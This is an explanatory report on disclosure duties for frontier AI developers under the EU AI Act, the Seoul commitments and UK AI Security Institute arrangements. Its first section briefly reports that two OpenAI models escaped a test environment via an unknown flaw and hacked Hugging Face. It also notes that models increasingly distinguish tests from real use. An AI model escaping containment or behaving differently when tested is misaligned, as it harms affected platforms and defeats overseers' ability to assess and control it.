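# Mandatory disclosure by frontier AI developers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

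## What is a disclosure duty, and which AI developers does it concern?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They test their own models, choose the safeguards and usually learn of failures first, so governments, customers and the public depend heavily on what they disclose. A disclosure duty is a legal rule that obliges a company to pass such information on. The European Union's AI Act contains one, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce it against developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many other firms' products. The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute and relies on voluntary agreements, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading companies made at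 a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The AI Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model and does not use the term "frontier developer". A provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time. All providers have some duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have heavier ones. The Act treats these models as able to cause large-scale harm, and presumes this of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, but the Act still covers them if they supply the European market, as 高 (2026) explains in the Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

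### What developers know and outsiders do not

Test results are the clearest example of information that outsiders need developers to disclose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Each company judged for itself whether its safeguards were strong enough, and outsiders can review that judgement only if the company shares the tests behind it.

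*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025), which scores developers' openness each year, found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks. They disclose much less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part, whether anyone could repeat the work, and how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which can inflate scores. Without this information, readers cannot judge the results. Bengio and colleagues also note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a developer may miss a dangerous capability, and in that case a disclosure duty would not reveal it.

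Outsiders know least about the models that companies use internally. Developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for engineering and AI research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that they report what these models can do, what staff use them for, what safety measures apply, and who governs them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator's authority over a model may depend on facts such as the model's training computation or uses, which the regulator cannot compel the company to reveal until it has established that authority. When a product is public, the regulator can at least see that it exists.

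Disclosure can also concern failures. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

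### The four parts of a duty

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) uses the term "targeted transparency" for government rules that require companies or agencies to disclose information in a standard format for a specific purpose, such as reducing a risk. It distinguishes these rules from right-to-know laws, such as the US Freedom of Information Act, which open up government records in general. A disclosure duty on AI developers is a targeted rule, and lawmakers have to decide four things when they write one.

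- What the company must tell. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must produce a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, to take one item from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
- To whom. That summary goes to the public, because the provider has to publish it.
- When. California and New York, which have their own frontier AI laws, require large developers to submit summaries of certain risk assessments every quarter, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.
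- What happens if the company does not comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports.

The fourth part, an enforceable legal penalty, is easy to leave out. EU duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. The Seoul commitments carry no legal penalty, so they count as promises however detailed they are.

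### Three audiences

Publication has the widest reach, because anyone can read a published document, compare it with a rival's and point out what is missing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, civil society and academic researchers can all work from the same information. It also notes that a published document may expose personal data, security weaknesses or trade secrets, and that preparing it takes time. However, a company can usually describe the general risks of its models without helping an attacker, especially where other people have already demonstrated those risks.

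Confidential reporting to a regulator suits details that would help an attacker. The quarterly summaries in California and New York are of this type, and cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. But nobody else can check whether the regulator understood the report or acted on it. The line between confidential and public material is already disputed. In a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's publication about its safety work, according to the transcript he posted (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

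Downstream providers are companies that build an AI system on another company's model, such as a software firm that turns a general-purpose model into a tool for hospitals. They need to know what the model can and cannot do before they can take responsibility for their own product. They also have a commercial reason to complain when the documentation is poor, and the European Commission has opened a separate channel through which they can report a model's provider.

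### Licensing, testing and labelling

A disclosure duty leaves the decision to release a model with the company, whereas a licence is permission that an authority can refuse. The two can look alike in practice. New York, for example, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. Such a filing becomes a licence only if an official may reject it because the model is unsafe. Weil and colleagues argue that a ban is better than disclosure for some hazards, such as mercury in food, where people would respond to a warning in different ways and some would still be harmed. The same argument applies to an AI model that could injure people who never chose to use it, and it is one reason some critics want more than disclosure.

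Mandatory testing requires a company to examine its model or let someone else do so, but not necessarily to reveal the results. Under a disclosure duty alone, a company that had run no tests could comply by truthfully saying so. Lawmakers therefore tend to combine the two. The AI Act, for example, gives the Commission power to demand documents and to evaluate models itself.

Labelling causes the most confusion, because EU officials also call it transparency. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes (realistic fake or altered images, video or audio) have had to carry a label. Generated content must also contain machine-readable marks. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on these rules. It is separate from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which model providers may sign to show that they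 comply with the Act. A label shows that a picture came from an AI system, but not whether the model behind it could help someone attack a power grid.

### How disclosure might change what a company does

Disclosure has an effect only if somebody acts on the information, and the most familiar way this happens is through pressure from outside the company. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to company accounts, and described what they call an action cycle. People notice the new information, understand it and change their choices; the company notices the change and responds by reducing the risk. The cycle can break at any of these steps. Few customers or investors will read a technical account of a model's risks, so journalists, researchers and specialist buyers would have to explain it to them. Rankings are one way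 to do this, but the early signs of their effect are modest. Wan and Klyman scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five landed in the middle of the index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Regulators can also use the same information to decide where to look next. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Such answers can lead to an evaluation, a fine or an order to correct a fault, but they are written by the companies themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their use of computing power and their test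 results. Without that capacity, a regulator may end up relying on answers from companies that are not candid.

Disclosure can make a developer easier to hold liable in court. A developer that has recorded a risk in a formal report will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the risk, and a false report can itself be an offence. After the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001, prosecutors alleged that its executives had fraudulently hidden huge losses from investors, who were entitled to accurate accounts. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep reports short and vague.

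The last route does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the disclosure. To report on a risk, a company has to assess it and someone senior has to sign the result, which may reveal problems that nobody had been looking for. Weil and colleagues cite research on chemical companies that had to disclose their toxic pollution, some of which took steps to cut it before the public or the press had reacted. This is consistent with self-examination, but equally consistent with managers expecting bad publicity and acting before it came. The difference matters for confidential reports, which could prompt self-examination but would give managers little reason to fear publicity.

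### The AI Office and the AI Security Institute

The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models in the EU. It belongs to the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, under the Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). According to the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and entrusts the work to the Office, while national authorities handle most of the rest of the Act. The Office also helps to write codes of practice and develops methods for testing models, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. Pisonero Hernández reported in 2026, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, that the Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of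 them in its AI safety unit; Stan put the unit using the new powers at 36 people in late July. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body with no regulatory powers. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (IAPP, *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, 2024). It took its present name on 14 February 2025 (AI Security Institute, note to *Fourth progress report*). It tests leading models before and after release, with the developers' consent, and has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It does not approve or ban models, as the newspaper Eastern Eye points out, and the institute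 itself warns that its tests are not "government safety certificates". It does not publish some results because they contain sensitive material. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 2026, when a reorganisation split up that department's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Its dependence on consent has become more noticeable as ministers ask more of developers. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

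### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and sets up the AI Safety Institute | IAPP |
| 21 February 2024 | The decision creating the EU's AI Office takes effect | European Commission |
| May 2024 | Governments and companies meet in Seoul, where leading developers make voluntary safety commitments | Bengio and colleagues |
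| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | *European Artificial Intelligence Office* |
| 14 February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply, without enforcement | 高 |
| 7 May 2026 | EU lawmakers reach political agreement on amendments to the Act | European Commission |
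| July 2026 | OpenAI confirms that two of its models broke into Hugging Face | Stan |
| 22 July 2026 | The UK government announces AISI's move to the Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the duties on providers; labelling rules start to apply | European Commission |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Mätzler |
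| November 2026 | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents | Uuk |
| 30 November 2026 | The UK Prime Minister calls for international agreement on AI safety, including openness about risks | Prime Minister's Office |
| 2 December 2026 | Extra time runs out for older AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output | 高 |

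## What have developers voluntarily agreed to disclose?

Until the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, frontier developers chose what to tell European governments about safety, and in the UK they still do. They made their main promises between October 2023 and May 2024, around two AI summits that the British government hosted or co-chaired. Most later disputes over whether developers broke them depend on the promises' exact wording.

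### The safety policies of October 2023

In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, set out in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", under which a developer decides in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. The government published its own guide to good practice the same day, but called it a point of reference rather than mandatory policy.

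Outsiders could compare the companies' policies with the guide's 42 practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues formed a group of fifteen researchers and gave each company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic reached 82% of the possible total, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had already published a capability scaling policy, and no company did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities.

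This rapid review assessed what the companies had written, not what they did. Amazon's answer was short, which lowered its score, and Anthropic seems to have lost points by taking a question about training data to mean only user data. Even so, the weak scores on informing governments are notable because the companies were writing at a government's request.

### What companies agreed at Bletchley

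Governments and companies discussed testing on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, and the British accounts differ in how firm an agreement they describe. The chair's summary (UK Government, 2023) reported that countries and developers had agreed to "state-led testing" of new models before release. The fuller statement on that session, *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023), is more cautious. Participants acknowledged that outside evaluation should take place before and after release, and expressed a "shared ambition" to work together. No company committed to handing over a particular model by a particular date.

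The fuller statement also makes each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in its own country. Governments would plan to share the results with other countries where companies deploy the model, if they could do so safely. Most leading developers are American, so under this wording the UK would depend largely on American tests, or on whatever the companies chose to give AISI directly.

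Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given AISI the access for pre-release testing they had agreed to at Bletchley. Asked by Computer Weekly whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Google DeepMind gives a more favourable account in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), which says the company has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models but does not separate tests before release from tests after it. The public statement from Bletchley contains no terms of access, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three companies broke a promise or were still negotiating the details.

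### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation, traces the idea to the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, and notes that one signatory, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains several promises about disclosure.

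- Each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.
- Each company would be publicly transparent about how it was putting these commitments into practice. It could hold information back if publication would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".
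- It would share more detailed information, which it could not publish, with "trusted actors", including its home government or a body appointed by that government, "as appropriate".
- It would explain how outsiders such as governments and academics took part in assessing its models and checking that it followed its framework, if they took part at all.
- If its approach changed, it would publish an update with its reasons.

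The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, including publicly reporting their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Developers usually do this in a system card, a document published with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

The company decides whether an exception applies, and the text does not require it to tell anyone when it uses one. The text also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A company may treat AISI as a trusted actor, but the commitments do not require American developers to give the institute anything.

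The commitments are also weak on timing, because they set a deadline for the safety framework but none for reporting on each model's capabilities. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, but they did not settle what they would share at those early stages. Belfield (2025) addresses this question in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

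### Who published a safety framework?

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original sixteen in February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). The table sorts all twenty companies according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
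|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing governance practices), Samsung Electronics (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

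The Midas Project, an American watchdog, checked whether the original sixteen companies had met their commitments by the deadline of 10 February 2025. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, it graded each policy as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the project found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. This fits METR's list, which shows that ten of the original sixteen have a framework.

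Meeting every part of the commitment did not earn a high grade. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the project's press release as republished by the Journal of Cyber Policy, reported a top grade of B- for Anthropic and an F for six companies. It described the risk thresholds as vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. These grades are one campaigning organisation's judgement and are harder to check than whether a framework exists.

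The deadline seems to have had an effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update to the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had already counted twelve, so most of the new frameworks must have appeared in the first three months of the year, around the time of the Paris summit.

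After that the number stopped growing. METR's December 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not kept their promise. Once the summit had passed, companies that had published nothing faced no further deadline and no penalty.

Several published frameworks also lack elements that the Seoul text calls for. According to METR's December edition, nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On this stricter count, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published what they promised, although the six include most of the companies at the frontier.

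Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. The Seoul text allows revisions if the company explains its reasons publicly, and a framework that never changed would soon be out of date. But revisions make it harder to hold a company to its original promise, because outsiders have to know which version applied when the company released a given model.

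For some developers, publishing a framework is no longer voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories for a similar document. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly relies on these frameworks to hold companies to account. The voluntary commitment gave lawmakers a model, though not every company that signed it kept to it.

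Companies have also kept other voluntary promises unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research on earlier commitments, which found that companies did best at marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst at protecting model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Companies have the most reason to keep quiet about security, so the low score may partly reflect protections they haven't disclosed.

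### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-known accusation that a developer broke its Seoul commitments concerns Google. On 25 March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, its name for a system card. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April. Critics complained that the card contained too little detail to show whether Google had followed its own safety framework. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined Gemini 2.5.

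Neither side could settle the argument from the text of the commitments. They make no exception for experimental releases, and ordinary users could already use the model, so Google's distinction between experimental and general release did not come from the commitments. But they also set no date for publishing a model's test results, so Google could be weeks late by the industry's usual standards and still maintain that it had kept its word. Google's reply about AISI addressed a slightly different complaint, since testing by a government body may make a model safer but does not give the public the information that Google had promised to publish.

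### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In October 2023 the G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a questionnaire in which companies report how they apply the code. The questions cover risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, the marking of AI-generated content, safety research and wider benefits to society. The OECD posts the answers online, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because everyone answers the same questions, readers can compare companies more easily than with the Seoul frameworks, which each developer organises in its own way. However, the answers mostly describe a company's general practices rather than the test results of a particular model. No outside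 auditor checks the answers, and companies face no penalty for vague ones.

### What AISI receives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the UK, developers share information they do not publish mainly with AISI. The government has signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies, but these mostly cover other subjects, such as using AI in public services and attracting investment.

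The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, published in February 2025, has one paragraph on AISI, in which the two sides agree to continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to work together to reduce those risks. The memorandum contains no terms on access to models. In July 2025, OpenAI agreed to a closer exchange of technical information with AISI in a memorandum that is also voluntary.

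Google DeepMind's agreement is more specific. Under the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), the company will give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. It will also exchange information about capabilities and their real-world effects, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The agreement runs for 36 months. Isaac and Larter add that the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research, for example on how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

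The published terms leave most practical questions open:

- Kind of access. AISI has sometimes received much more than an ordinary customer would. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes work in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government teams deep access to their systems. The teams then tried to defeat the safeguards so that the companies could strengthen them. But neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's memorandum defines a minimum.
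- Timing. Neither memorandum fixes how long before release AISI must receive a model. "Priority" access could mean several weeks or a few days.
- Publication. Neither contains a clause on who decides what the public sees. Google DeepMind expects to publish joint reports with the institute, which in practice means that both sides have to agree on them.
- Refusal. Both memoranda state that they are voluntary and not legally binding, so a company can refuse any request, including a request to test the model at all.

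Private contracts may contain detailed terms that help AISI do its work, but those terms would not help the public judge whether a company had done what it agreed to do.

### When access stopped, and two ways to read it

Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

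The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its pre-release access to models (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Much of this work depends on the company's engineers wanting to help. A law can oblige a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to oblige its staff to explain how a safeguard works, suggest where it might fail and spend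 weeks repairing it with the testers who broke it. If the law made every finding a possible ground for a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve each conversation. On this view, ministers have received more information through voluntary cooperation than they would have through legislation.

Critics reply that such cooperation lasts only while it suits the company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn that AISI's way of working has been under threat because it relies on developers' goodwill. The record since 2023 partly supports the critics. The reported delays of 2024, the eight missing frameworks and the late Gemini card led to some criticism of the companies but no other consequences. AISI also cannot insist on seeing the model that worries it most, which is the one a company would have most reason to hold back.

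The critics have stronger evidence about the reliability of voluntary cooperation than about the companies' motives. At least part of the pressure in September 2026 came from the White House, which a company with its headquarters, staff and largest customers in the United States could hardly ignore. A British statute would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a legal reason to cooperate with AISI, but it would also have exposed them to conflicting demands from two governments. The supporters' claim that a legal duty would have discouraged cooperation is harder to test, because the UK has never imposed one. Their best evidence is the depth of access that AISI has had when relations were good. They have less evidence about what happens when relations are strained, since Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time Narayan announced that testing would continue.

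## What does the EU AI Act require developers to disclose?

The EU AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose model on the European market to document how it built the model and share parts of that documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to the AI Office or to downstream providers. The Act entitles the public to a summary of the training content, but not to safety test results.

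### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In July 2026 the EU amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. It did not change the duties of model providers in Articles 51 to 55 or the annexes that list what providers must document, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with every amendment marked.

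Two amendments elsewhere in the Act do affect model developers. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. It also says that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies. A provider can still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

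Under the other amendment, companies that supply an AI model for use in a high-risk system will have to agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and other help they will give. The original wording covered suppliers of systems, tools and components but did not mention models. This rule is in the postponed part of the Act, so it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

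### Which models the duties cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

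Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses training computation as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a general-purpose model must have been trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions). It must also be able to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not qualify, however much computation its developer used. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

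Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Few companies do that much additional training, so most businesses that adapt an existing model remain downstream providers and receive information instead of having to supply it.

The Act is less clear about models that a developer keeps for its own use. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which suggests that an internal model creates no duties. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, supports this reading if the model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.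 Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties, so a developer could dispute whether it must disclose anything about a powerful model that it never releases.

### The threshold for systemic risk

A model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

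For a standard language model, engineers estimate this figure as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments from which it learns. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

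6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model has systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was about this size. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would need about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the guide figure for a general-purpose model but far below the systemic-risk threshold.

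Many newer large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers the formula's estimate. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. However, the Act counts cumulative computation, and another recital includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so a provider near the threshold has to add these to its estimate for the main training run.

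Computation is a convenient test because a company knows how much it used before it has tested the model. But computation does not measure danger, and better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when such developments make it necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

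### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after learning that it will. In the example above, training would pass 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through. But a company that has planned a run of this size already knows that it will cross the threshold, and under the guidelines it should estimate the computation before training starts. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the European Commission likewise says the duty applies when providers know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

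The AI Office can therefore learn of a powerful model months before its release, without having to ask. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which may be little more than a calculation of its training computation. Nobody can test the finished model for dangerous capabilities at that stage.

A provider can contest the classification when it sends the notification. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52*, it must show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier.

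The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, computation, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users, among other criteria. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

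### Technical documentation for the AI Office

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date, unless the open-source exemption applies. They must give it to the AI Office or to national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents.

- A general description covers the model's intended tasks, the systems into which others can integrate it, its acceptable-use policy, release date, distribution methods and licence.
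- The design section covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, and the main design choices with the reasons for them.
- The data section covers the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, how the provider obtained and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases.
- The resources section covers the computation used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

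For models with systemic risk, the provider must add a detailed account of its evaluations, including the criteria, measurements and results. Where applicable, it must also describe adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly, and explain how the system's software components fit together. These additions would supply much of the detail that Wan and Klyman found missing from companies' published evaluations, but only to the authorities.

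The annex leaves the provider some discretion by requiring information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". More importantly, the provider has to prepare the file but must supply it only "on request", so under the Act alone it can wait for the AI Office to ask before sending anything. The Office therefore has to know enough about a model to decide when a request is worthwhile.

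Providers based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its other duties. It also keeps a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model enters the market. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. This could alert the Office to a problem the provider would prefer to hide, although the provider chooses the representative.

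### Information for downstream providers

A provider must also make information available to companies that intend to build its model into their own AI systems. This information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*.

Annex XII sets the minimum information that developers must give customers. Much of it also appears in Annex XI, including the model's architecture, number of parameters and the origin of its training data. Annex XII adds practical details such as the maximum length of an input, the necessary software versions, and how the model works with outside hardware or software. Unlike Annex XI, it does not require developers to disclose the training computation, energy consumption or detailed evaluation results. A customer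 could argue that it needs some test results to understand a model's limitations, but the Act does not specify which ones.

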